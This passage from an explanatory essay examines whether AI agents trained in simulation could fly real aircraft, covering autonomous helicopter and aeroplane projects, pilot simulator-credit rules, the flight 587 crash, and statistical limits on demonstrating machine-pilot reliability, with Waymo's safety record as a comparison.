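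The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the software in the later flights was very different from the version first installed. They learned from each flight and revised the system before the next, as the Stanford team did with its helicopters. Lines of code are a crude measure of effort, and the total doesn't show how many of the changes fixed mistakes in the agents themselves.

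### Full-size aircraft that fly themselves

In February 2022, a full-size Black Hawk helicopter using Sikorsky's MATRIX system flew for about 30 minutes over Fort Campbell in Kentucky with nobody on board. In October 2025, Sikorsky unveiled a version of the Black Hawk with cargo doors in place of the cockpit.

Sikorsky had been developing MATRIX since 2013 for a helicopter it had been building since the 1970s. Its engineers knew the aircraft well, could test their software on it, and could measure the side effects that Fletcher had found to be wrong in simulations.

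The 2022 flight showed that a machine can fly a helicopter, at least on a planned route, but not that a general AI agent could teach itself to fly one. No general agent at the time could have developed such a system, so people engineered it, though it may contain learned parts.

The American company Merlin Labs is developing a system that flies a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aeroplane often used for cargo. *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, a 2026 CNN report by Muntean, describes a demonstration flight in Rhode Island. The system listened to a person playing an air traffic controller, answered by radio in a synthetic voice and turned the aeroplane after the test pilot said "Authorize". It then landed in a slight crosswind with the pilot's hands off the controls.

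A learned language-processing model handles the radio instructions. Muntean doesn't say whether the software that moves the controls was learned or written by hand, so the flight isn't clear evidence of transfer from simulation. Merlin says it has completed hundreds of test flights and is still working towards FAA certification. It also has a contract worth more than $100 million to bring the system to the US Air Force's C-130 cargo aircraft. The company's chief executive says the aim is to put AI alongside human pilots and that pilotless passenger flights are still far off.

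Reliable Robotics is also automating the Caravan, and in 2023 it flew one with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised. *Autonomous cargo ops gets approval in the US* (Chandra, 2026), published in April, said the company would soon carry cargo between Albuquerque, Santa Fe and Durango under an FAA pilot programme, before its system was fully certified. Chandra expected at least two projects in the programme to begin commercial flights by late September. He runs a company that sells AI to the aviation industry, and his newsletter describes plans, so it isn't good evidence that the flights took place.

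He also writes that the cargo flights would have no pilot on board, though a person might still control them remotely. In a recent test of the company's equipment for avoiding other aircraft, a remote pilot flew the Caravan through more than 50 planned encounters. It isn't clear from the newsletter which parts of the system are learned.

Accidents still happen at this scale. Chandra reports that the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet designed to accompany fighter aircraft, crashed just after take-off in California on April 6, 2026. Nobody was hurt, and test flights stopped while investigators looked for the cause. The crash may have had nothing to do with the aircraft's AI.

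### What the successes have in common

One explanation for these successes is that simulator training carries over to real machines when the task is narrow and engineers have measured the physics well and can tolerate failures. The table compares five of the cases in which a learned system flew. For the first four, it gives the number of authors as a rough guide to how many people did the engineering.

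| System | Task | Knowledge of the physics | Real data used | People | Cost of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | Race on one track | Measured, then corrected on that track | Tracked flights, including 50 seconds for the final correction | 6 authors | A small drone |
| Delft racer | Race on one track | Approximate, with real forces sometimes more than 30% off | Flight logs and images from the drone itself | 9 authors | A small drone |
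| 40-gram drone | Hover, fly to a point, backflip | Well measured at low speed, with no aerodynamics | Bench tests and short flights | 4 authors | A very small drone |
| Interceptor | Chase one aircraft | Moderate, plus a bug that made turning too hard | Three flights to fit the model | 3 authors | A model aeroplane |
| X-62A | Dogfight at close range | Based on a jet that engineers have studied for decades | 21 flights, with software changes along the way | Several teams | A fighter jet and its crew |

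The explanation fits narrow tasks best. Every system in the table does one thing or a few closely related things, and the racing policies trained on one track failed on others. But Green and colleagues' results suggest that broader training can allow broader tasks. A policy can fly a new track if it has trained on enough different ones, so the limit is how much of the real-world variation it will face is covered in training.

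The evidence on how accurate the simulated physics must be is more mixed. The Delft racer and the interceptor both flew despite large errors in their simulators, probably thanks to domain randomisation. But randomisation wasn't enough in Swift's simulated tests, and a moderate amount worked best for the smallest drone. Several of the worst problems came from cameras, delays and data rates. Engineers therefore need to measure the whole system that connects the policy to the aircraft, as Sun and colleagues did, and this may matter more than modelling lift more precisely.

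The X-62A appears to be an exception to the pattern that failures were tolerable, since crashing a crewed jet is unacceptable. But the safety pilots could take over from the agents, so most mistakes would have ended a test run without destroying the aircraft. The same arrangement could work for a helicopter if the pilot has enough height and time to recover.

These cases can't fully test the explanation, because researchers are more likely to publish a project that ended in a successful flight. Many projects that were also narrow, well measured and cheap may have failed without being published. The 120 policies behind the interceptor's one reported success give some idea of how much trial and error a published result can leave out.

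In all five projects, people also did work that a general agent would have to do itself or request. They decided what to measure, noticed that data were arriving too slowly, and chose which policy was safe enough to try. An agent could do much of the programming and might find a wrong data rate by reading the logs. It could also ask for measurements, as the coding agent did in Nehme and colleagues' project.

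## Human pilots train in simulators, so why is that not enough for an AI agent?

An experienced airline pilot can qualify to fly a new type of jet without having flown one. *Zero Flight Time Training (ZFTT)*, from the training school BAA Training, describes a course in which such pilots earn a type rating, the qualification for one type of aircraft, entirely in a simulator. The pilot's first landing in the real aircraft can then be on a scheduled flight, with a training captain in the next seat and passengers on board.

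Regulators came to accept this in steps. In 1973, the FAA let airline captains do part of their regular proficiency check in a simulator if they also made two landings in the real aeroplane, and it expanded the use of simulators again in 1980. Some changes of aircraft don't require even a simulator. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has a rule called *FCL.700 Circumstances in which class or type ratings are required*, which lets pilots move between some variants of an aircraft after "familiarisation". This requires only additional knowledge, which pilots can get by reading.

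Human pilots' simulator training is a serious objection to the idea that an AI agent needs practice on the real machine. If a good simulator can prepare a person to carry passengers, the reality gap can't be very large, and an agent that passes the same test in the same simulator would seem to deserve the same licence.

### Who gets credit for simulator time

A full flight simulator is a full-size copy of one aircraft type's cockpit, with a view outside and a motion system. The FAA's *Aviation Training Device Credit for Pilot Certification* lists four levels of these, from A to D, and four levels of simpler flight training devices, from 4 to 7. EASA's new standards rate individual features, such as the cockpit layout, because a device can be accurate in one respect and crude in another.

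How much a pilot can use simulators depends on how much the pilot has already flown. eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience* gives the American rules for a first private licence, and eCFR's *§ 61.64 Use of a flight simulator and flight training device* gives those for type ratings. EASA's *FCL.205.H PPL(H)* gives the European rule for a private helicopter licence. For airliners, European rules set the minimum experience for a course with no real flying, and *Approval of airplane ZFT type rating training courses*, from Jordan's regulator CARC, uses the same minimums.

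| Pilot | What the rules require | What a simulator can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner, helicopter, US | 40 hours, including 10 solo | 2.5 hours, or 5 at a certified training centre |
| Beginner, helicopter, Europe | 45 hours, including 10 solo | 5 hours |
| Qualified pilot, new helicopter type, US | For example, 1,000 hours in two other types | The whole flying test, at level C or D |
| Airline pilot, new airliner type, Europe | 1,500 hours on comparable aircraft, or 500 with the best simulators | All the flying before the first supervised flights |

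Simpler devices follow the same pattern. According to EASA's *Advantages of Simulators (FSTDs) in Helicopter Flight Training*, a flight training device can replace up to 67% of the flight hours for a new helicopter type, but no more than 33% for beginners.

American pilots can take the whole test for a new type of helicopter in a simulator. But those with too little experience can't command that type until a qualified captain has watched them fly the real helicopter for 25 hours. They can avoid this restriction by doing part of the test, including a take-off and a landing, in a real helicopter.

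So under the rules, the simulator is a way for pilots who have already learned to fly in real aircraft to learn how another aircraft differs. An agent that has only practised in simulation is in the position of a beginner, who gets credit for at most five hours of simulator time.

### How much flying a simulator hour saves

Researchers measure the value of a training simulator by its transfer effectiveness ratio, the number of real flight hours that each simulator hour saves:

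ratio = (flight hours needed without the simulator − flight hours needed with it) ÷ simulator hours

Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured how many flight hours a ground trainer saved beginners learning to fly a Piper Cherokee, a light aeroplane. They randomly assigned students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in the trainer and recorded how many flight hours each student needed to pass the final test. Students with no trainer time needed an average of 45.42 flight hours, and those with three hours needed 40.26. The ratio for the three-hour group was therefore (45.42 − 40.26) ÷ 3 = 1.72 flight hours saved per trainer hour.

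| Simulator hours | Average flight hours to pass | Saved per simulator hour, overall | Saved per simulator hour since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | | |
| 3 | 40.26 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

An early hour in a simulator can save more than an hour of flying because the pilot gets more practice in that time. Vertical Aviation International's *Helicopter Simulation Training* explains that a pilot in a simulator can repeat a manoeuvre immediately instead of flying back to the starting point. Later hours saved much less, and at 1972 prices the simulator stopped paying for itself between the fourth and fifth hour.

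A company training people would stop there, but an agent's simulator hours cost almost nothing, so it could practice for a million hours. Judging by the table, the extra hours would probably save little flight time. The last four simulator hours saved about 42% as much as the four before them. If the savings kept shrinking at that rate, unlimited further practice would save only about another half hour, and the student would still need more than 37 hours in the air.

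That extrapolation is rough. The trainer was primitive by modern standards, and the course needed about 25 flight hours just to introduce everything in the test. Each group had only 9 to 14 students who passed, and the averages leave out those who failed. When Povenmire and Roscoe instead measured when a student's scores reached a set standard, the averages were similar to before, but the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

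Results may also depend on who is teaching. In an earlier experiment, 11 hours in the same model of trainer saved 11.0 flight hours, compared with 7.2 on the equivalent measure in 1972. Povenmire and Roscoe suspect that the instructors had been more enthusiastic when the trainers were new, but this difference too could be due to chance.

Later studies haven't reliably established how much flight time simulator practice saves. Taylor, Lintern and colleagues (1997), in *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices*, found that practice on a desktop computer saved 15% to more than 40% of the flight time for some instrument-flying exercises. For others, it saved no time, or students needed up to 25% more. In a simulation association's survey, reported by the aviation news outlet AIN (2024), student pilots with home simulators estimated that they had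 saved 5.5 flight hours on average. Rantanen and Talleur, in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, reviewed 19 studies spanning 56 years and found it hard to draw clear conclusions about how best to use trainers.

### A desktop pilot in a real Cessna

Sometimes simulator practice is enough for a first flight. Smithsonian magazine's *The Experiment, Part One* describes Tyler Sparks, a 46-year-old engineer who had spent many hours on home flight software and thought he could take off and land a real aeroplane. A flying instructor agreed to sit beside him in a Cessna 172 and stay silent unless he had to take over. The instructor expected to take over, because home software doesn't reproduce the feel of the controls or the sensations of flight.

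Smithsonian magazine's *The Experiment, Part Two* describes how Sparks drifted halfway from the centre of the runway to its left edge during take-off. The instructor was about to take over when Sparks finally pressed the right pedal hard enough to stop the drift. He then flew round the airport, at one point much too fast, and landed well.

The instructor helped him by explaining the flap switch before the flight, correcting a compass instrument, pointing to show when to turn, and drawing his attention to the lights that show whether an aircraft is on the right approach path. The instructor thought the nearly windless weather had made the flight possible, and he still advises other simulator users not to try it.

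The flight shows that a cheap simulator can teach someone enough to land an aeroplane on a calm day, but we can learn little about how often this would work from one volunteer who was confident enough to propose the test. Sparks would also have had less time to find the right amount of pedal in a hovering helicopter.

### When a simulator teaches the wrong thing

On November 12, 2001, American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York soon after take-off. All 260 people aboard and five on the ground died, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The plane, an Airbus A300-600, had flown into another airliner's wake. The first officer responded by pushing the rudder pedals hard one way and then the other, until the tail fin broke off under about twice the largest load its designers expected in service.

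NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) describes a simulator exercise that the accident pilot had done in the airline's training on recovering from extreme angles. Instructors told pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet. The simulated aircraft then rolled about 10 degrees one way and past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure it rolled steeply, the software disabled the pilot's roll and rudder controls until the aircraft had tilted 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. The pilots didn't know this, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

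A pilot in this exercise could learn to push the controls as far as they would go and hold them there. This did no harm while the controls were disabled, and it sped up the recovery once they worked again. The exercise also taught pilots to expect a violent roll that was unrealistic for an aircraft of that size. In reports by pilots of large airliners between 1988 and 1999, a wake usually tilted the aircraft by 30 degrees or less, and never by more than 60.

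The exercise couldn't show pilots what large rudder movements do in a real A300. The rudder first swings the nose sideways, and only then does the aircraft roll, so it can keep rolling after the pilot has reversed the pedals. The simulator also let the pedals move too far. At 240 knots, the real aircraft should limit pedal travel to 7.9 degrees, but pilots who tried the exercise after the accident pushed the simulator's pedals between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees.

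Years earlier, in 1997, the Airbus chief test pilot had written that simulators were especially inaccurate when an aircraft was flying partly sideways. The same year, one of American's managers had warned that the airline's simulator training was likely to give pilots false confidence.

The NTSB concluded only that the exercise "could have caused" the first officer to form an exaggerated view of wakes, in findings that the FAA (2022) has republished. It named his excessive use of the rudder as the probable cause. The contributing factors were the sensitive rudder system and parts of the airline's training programme, which also included classroom lessons. Board members disagreed about which of the two factors to list first. The first officer also had a tendency to overreact. A captain who had seen him use the pedals this way in 1997 had never seen another pilot do it.

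Still, a reinforcement learning policy rewarded for a fast recovery would learn to hold full control inputs from the start, because the exercise did not penalise this. The NTSB suggested that simpler devices, such as simulators without motion, might be safer for this kind of awareness training because they are less likely to teach something false.

### What a human brings to the simulator

A person starts simulator training after decades of walking, driving and catching things, and already knows how it feels to tip over or slide. Sensors can measure tilt and acceleration more precisely than the inner ear can. But a policy that starts from random parameters learns what those measurements mean only from the simulator, so it has no way to detect when the simulator behaves unrealistically.

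A pilot converting to a new type also has many hours in other aircraft. A controller that had flown thousands of real hours in one helicopter might earn the same credit on another, but its developers would have to show that the skill carries over, which it didn't for Green and colleagues' single-track drone policies. An experienced pilot who changes aircraft still knows how to fly, while a newly trained policy may keep nothing the old one learned.

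Pilots also want to live, so they have a reason to turn back when something feels wrong, even if no procedure requires it. A policy avoids danger only as far as its reward and simulator represent it. Even a huge penalty for crashing, like the one Ng and colleagues used, won't teach a policy to avoid a fatal manoeuvre if the simulator treats it as safe. Fear doesn't always help pilots, though. The first officer of flight 587 reacted too strongly to a wake, apparently because he thought wakes were more dangerous than they were.

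Finally, a student has an instructor, who can see a bad habit forming and take the controls. American beginners must spend at least 20 of their 40 hours with one. Correction does not always work, however. The captain who saw the first officer's pedal movements in 1997 told him to be less aggressive, but the habit persisted.

People could give an agent some of these advantages. A safety pilot could sit beside it, as the instructor sat beside Sparks, and its developers could let it build up real flight hours gradually. But the agent would then no longer be learning only from a manual and a simulator.

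### Practice without limit and one mistake in every aircraft

Machines have some advantages over human students. A policy can practise an engine failure a million times, from every height and in every wind the simulator can produce, while a person might get a few dozen tries. A stored policy also doesn't lose skill between flights, whereas EASA's rules require many pilots who haven't flown a variant for two years to train again or pass a check.

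Once a controller flies well, the operator can also easily copy it to every helicopter of the same type, and can learn a lot about all the copies from a long test of one. An airline, by contrast, has to train each pilot separately, and each one learns something slightly different.

But if that controller has a fault, every helicopter has it. Suppose it mishandles a situation that arises once in 10,000 flights. A fleet of 500 helicopters, each making four flights a day, would meet that situation every five days on average. If 500 human pilots flew the fleet instead and only one had the same bad habit, that pilot would meet the situation about once in seven years. American Airlines gave the same training to many pilots, but the captain's recollection suggests that very few of them went on to use the rudder as the first officer did, so variation between pilots limited the damage.

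A second copy of the controller wouldn't help as a co-pilot either, because it would make the same mistake at the same moment.

Copying also spreads corrections quickly. American Airlines gave its A300 pilots classroom training on the rudder system in early 2003, more than a year after the crash. An operator could update every copy of a controller overnight, but any new mistake in the update would also reach the whole fleet.

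## How reliable would a machine pilot have to be, and how could that be shown?

A pilot that succeeds on 99% of its flights has only about a 37% chance of making 100 flights without a failure (0.99¹⁰⁰). The figures in the table are for independent flights that all carry the same risk.

| Success rate per flight | Chance of 100 clean flights | Chance of 1,000 clean flights |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
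| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% |

Real failures may cluster, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did in AeroCopilotBench. A controller that fails only in strong crosswinds could fly 100 times without crashing in a calm month and then crash several times in a stormy week.

Small risks also add up within a flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, write the chance of at least one failure as

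1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Flight-control software processes at least ten sets of sensor readings a second. If it went wrong on one set in a million, it would have a 3.5% chance of failing in any given hour. To keep the risk of failure on a ten-hour flight down to one in a billion, it could go wrong on only about three sets in a million billion.

### Failures, accidents and deaths

Many failures are harmless. Stopping two metres from the target counts as a failure in a drone benchmark, but a helicopter that lands that far off its mark usually hasn't hurt anyone. Aviation safety statistics give accidents and fatal accidents per flight hour, so they can't be compared directly with a success rate per attempt.

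American helicopters had 3.72 accidents per 100,000 flight hours between 2020 and 2024, according to the *Monthly Safety Report* (2024) from the US Helicopter Safety Team (USHST), a partnership between the FAA and the industry. About one in six of those accidents was fatal, a rate of 0.63 per 100,000 hours. The fatal rate has been falling, and HeliHub's *US helicopter industry enjoys record safe year in 2024* (2025) puts it at 0.44 for 2024, the lowest in 25 years.

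The risk depends on the kind of flying. The averages for 2021 to 2025 come from USHST's *Monthly Safety Report* (2026).

| Type of flying (US rules) | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Private and other general flying (Part 91) | 0.62 |
| Carrying loads outside the aircraft (Part 133) | 0.58 |
| Charter and air taxi (Part 135) | 0.37 |
| Crop spraying and other farm work (Part 137) | 1.38 |

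Charter flying is the fairest comparison for a machine pilot that carries passengers. It has about 0.37 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, or one in about 270,000 hours. The safety team wants to reduce that rate to 0.17 per 100,000 hours, so a machine that only matched today's pilots would fall well short of the industry's goal.

To compare this with a success rate, suppose each flight lasts half an hour. Charter pilots then have a fatal accident about once in 540,000 flights. A machine pilot with a 99% success rate fails once in 100 flights. If every failure were fatal, it would have fatal accidents about 5,400 times as often as the human pilots. If only one failure in 1,000 were fatal, it would still have them about five times as often. The 99% figure doesn't show what share of failures would be fatal.

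A machine pilot's failure rate can be measured per hour or per flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that failures in flight-control equipment are most likely to endanger an aircraft during take-off and landing. A rate per flight may therefore be more informative than a rate per hour, especially for helicopters that make many short trips. For emergency equipment, they suggest measuring the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the equipment fails when it is needed. This would suit a controller that takes over only after an engine failure.

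### The target for aircraft systems

Aircraft equipment has to meet a much stricter standard than pilots do. Littlewood and Strigini write that the most frequently quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. This figure is for civil transport aeroplanes, but it is also a reasonable yardstick for a passenger helicopter's flight controls, since losing control in the air is just as deadly.

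The limit of one failure in a billion flight hours is so strict partly because a large fleet flies a lot of hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, so each one can add only a little risk.

The charter accident rate is about 3,700 times higher than this target, but it includes accidents caused by weather, mechanical faults and pilots' mistakes, while the target applies to equipment. It is hard to say which figure a machine pilot should be judged against, because it is equipment that does a pilot's job.

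The case for using human pilots' crash rate as the target is that the machine replaces a human, so passengers are better off as soon as it crashes less often. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that because human surgeons fail fairly often, a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk. The case for the stricter target is that every copy of a machine pilot has the same faults, and that a program working the controls can fail in the same ways as any other flight-control system. Matching human pilots is a sensible minimum, but regulators already demand more of an autopilot and would have trouble explaining why a less predictable program should get an easier test.

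The one-in-a-billion requirement also doesn't cover software faults, which would be the main worry with a machine pilot. Regulators have judged software mainly by how carefully its developers worked. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall their objection that regulators require a very low failure probability and then accept evidence that can't establish one.

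### The rule of three

If a controller makes n flights without a failure, its true failure rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, suppose the chance of failure on each flight is p. The chance of n clean flights in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make a result this good less than 5% likely, so the limit is where

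(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The limit is therefore

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, the failure rate could be as high as 3% after 100 flights without a failure. After the Stanford team's 25 undamaged autorotation landings, it could be as high as about 11% (the rule gives 12% because it is less exact for short tests).

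The rule also gives the number of clean hours a test needs to support a given claim. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 helicopters that each fly 1,000 hours a year.

| Claim | Clean hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 fatal accident in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 3 years |
| No worse than charter pilots (0.37 in 100,000) | 810,000 | 8 years |
| Fewer than 1 catastrophic failure in a billion hours | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

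Helicopters in the United States together fly about 3 million hours a year, so they would need 1,000 years to fly 3 billion.

To be likely to pass such a test, a machine would also have to be much safer than the level being claimed. A machine exactly as safe as charter pilots would average about three fatal accidents in 810,000 hours, and would have only a 5% chance of having none. A machine twice as safe would still have only a 22% chance of having none. The claim could still be supported after one fatal accident, but the test would need over 50% more hours.

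Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with a different argument. If someone knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, then under a standard way of representing that ignorance, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. To justify even odds on a billion hours, people would therefore have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing or start with strong reasons to trust it.

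### The best records for learned robot skills

*RL-100* (2025) reports the best result over repeated trials for a learned skill. Its robot policies, which started from human demonstrations and then improved by practising on the real robot, succeeded in 1,000 of 1,000 trials across eight tasks, including folding a towel, pouring and unscrewing.

Other robots do much worse. *VLAConf* (2026), a study of how well software can predict whether a policy will succeed, reports 151 runs of a robot arm on three tasks. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) tests a policy designed to cope with faulty depth-camera readings, with 30 trials on each task. It also gives Wilson intervals, which show the range of true success rates that fit a result at 95% confidence. The table applies the same formula to all five results.

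| Source | Task | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL-100* | Eight tasks combined | 1,000 of 1,000 | 99.6% to 100% |
| *VLAConf* | Putting a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 87% to 99% |
| *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding* | Fitting a gear | 25 of 30 | 66% to 93% |
| *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding* | Taking the lid off a dish | 20 of 30 | 49% to 81% |
| *VLAConf* | Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 36% to 64% |

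Thirty trials give only a rough estimate of reliability. If a robot fits a gear 25 times in 30, its true success rate might be anywhere from about two in three to more than nine in ten. Such a test can still show that one method is better than another if the difference is large. In the same comparison, the best older method fitted the gear 11 times in 30, and its interval of 22% to 55% doesn't overlap with the new method's.

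A perfect score in 1,000 trials is much stronger evidence, but by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or one attempt in 333. That figure treats the eight tasks as interchangeable. If the trials were evenly divided, each task had 125, and the failure rate on any one of them could be as high as 2.4%.

*RL-100* claims that these results meet "deployment-level requirements". That may be true for folding towels, where a failure wastes a few seconds, but it would not be true for flying passengers. If each trial took a minute, the whole series would total 17 hours, while matching charter pilots would require 810,000 clean hours.

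High success rates are still unusual in robotics. ENPIRE's 99% on tasks such as organising pins is similar to the results in *RL-100*, but *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) reports that its best method averaged 75% on six tasks with a two-armed robot, which it presents as a 9-point improvement.

### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, calculated how long it would take to test flight software directly. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time between failures is about 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

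Developers fix each fault they find, so a program improves during the test. Butler and Finelli examined whether this helps enough. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed its bugs. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

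Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testers tend to find the common faults early. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a military-style command and control system. To reach an average time between failures of about 290 units, the program had to run for 22 times that long, and to reach about 1,050 units, it had to run for 70 times that long. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

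A fix can also introduce a new fault, and finding it by testing alone requires another long run of the program. This is a particular problem for a general AI agent that improves its controller by rewriting it. If the agent revises the controller after 50,000 hours without a failure, those hours are evidence about the old version. How well they predict the new version's reliability depends on how much has changed, and retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault.

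Cars pose the same problem on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't test-drive the cars far enough before selling them to prove their safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

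By their figures, injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million failure-free miles are enough to compare injury rates. A helicopter operator could similarly start by counting all accidents, not just fatal ones. It would need about 81,000 flight hours without an accident to show that its machine pilot's accident rate is no higher than the American average. But a machine might avoid the minor accidents that human pilots have, such as scraping a landing skid, and still have more fatal ones.

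Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that safety engineers miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try. Even Butler and Finelli accept that testers could measure extreme reliability in a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly, but not in flight controls, which have to act many times a second.

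A controller for emergency landings may be one of the cases where reliability can be measured. Suppose an engine fails once in 100,000 hours, and the operator will accept one botched landing in 10 million hours. The controller can then fail in at most 1% of engine failures. By the rule of three, 300 autorotations without a botched landing would support that 1% limit, while ordinary flying would need 30 million hours without one. The tests would have to include engine failures at awkward heights and over bad ground, because 300 easy landings are little evidence that the controller can handle a hard one. Testing engine failures also gives no evidence about a fault in the hover controller.

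### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Simulators can now supply the hours that real testing can't. If 10,000 copies of a simulator each ran 100 times faster than real time, they would fly 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but added that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and detects failures correctly.

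Even a small doubt about the simulator can outweigh billions of simulated hours. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would crash the real helicopter once in 10,000 hours. The average risk from that doubt alone is

0.01 × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1 in a million per hour

This is 1,000 times the one-in-a-billion target, and no further simulation can reduce it.

Engineers can use simulated time better by searching for failures on purpose. Most hours in the air are uneventful, so a test can start every run with the engine stopped or a gust about to hit. A search program can then change the wind, load and timing until the controller crashes. To turn the results into an accident rate, engineers add up, for every dangerous situation,

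how often it happens × how often the controller fails in it

Suppose a helicopter gets into a vortex ring once in 10,000 hours, and the controller fails to escape in one simulated case out of 1,000. Vortex rings would then cause one accident in 10 million hours, a much lower rate than human pilots' overall accident rate. But if the simulator gets the lift in a vortex ring wrong, the controller might fail half the time in a real helicopter. That would mean one accident in 20,000 hours. If every one of these accidents killed somebody, the rate would be about 13 times the fatal accident rate of charter flying.

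So a deliberate search needs an accurate simulator even more than ordinary testing does, because it concentrates on unusual conditions, where simulators are usually least accurate. Finding a crash gives engineers something specific to check and fix, but finding none may only mean that the simulator can't represent the dangerous situation.

Real accidents are a good source of situations to simulate, since we know they can happen. The robotaxi company Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own driving software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Accident investigators' reports could supply similar tests for a helicopter. These tests would leave out the mistakes that only a machine makes, such as the interceptor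 aeroplane's error when its clock ran too long. A helicopter spinning without its tail rotor is also harder to simulate than a car braking.

### Evidence from the design

Besides observing how a controller behaves, engineers can examine how it works, prove that it has certain properties, or point to a good record with similar designs. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed these kinds of evidence and found that each adds some confidence but not enough for the strictest reliability targets.

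A team's record is weak evidence that its next product will be extremely reliable, because the record covers few products. If the team's last n products were all extremely reliable, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will be too is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes this is 11 in 12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next one falls short.

A mathematical proof can be much stronger. Engineers might prove, for instance, that a control program never tilts the rotor beyond a set angle. But a proof applies to a description of the aircraft and its surroundings, so if that description has the wrong formula for lift, the proof may not hold for the real aircraft. This is less of a problem for proofs about how the program behaves inside the computer than for proofs about how the helicopter flies. By 2011 the tools for such proofs had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini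 complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Another approach is to have two teams write separate programs, so that one can take over if the other fails. This would be extremely reliable if the programs failed independently. In experiments the gain was much smaller, because some situations are hard for every team and both programs fail on them. The AI models in the Embodied First Exam also tended to fail at the same stages.

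Airliners have flown for decades with software that nobody tested for a billion hours, and most people are willing to fly on them. Littlewood and Strigini don't deny that such software can be reliable, but they argue that nobody could have known how reliable it was before it went into service. They mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

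They write that keeping a new design simple and close to an older one that works increases trust in it. A short control program like Sissingh's could have both advantages, while a neural network that an agent has just trained from scratch has neither. An agent therefore has a reason to write a simple program wherever one flies well enough, even if a trained policy would fly slightly better.

### Gradual deployment and Waymo's record

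If nobody can prove extreme reliability in advance, an operator can start with a lower requirement and collect evidence in service. Littlewood and Strigini call this an honest option because it calls for a public decision about acceptable risk instead of claiming more than the technical evidence supports. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations that can change as experience builds up.

Waymo has the best record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to its latest figures, announced on September 24.

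The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police records and official estimates of distance driven. It leaves out human driving on freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It also raises the injury crash figures for human drivers, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
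|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit while in traffic, whoever was at fault. The differences are far too large to be due to chance, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it reports the crashes to the federal safety regulator and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers.

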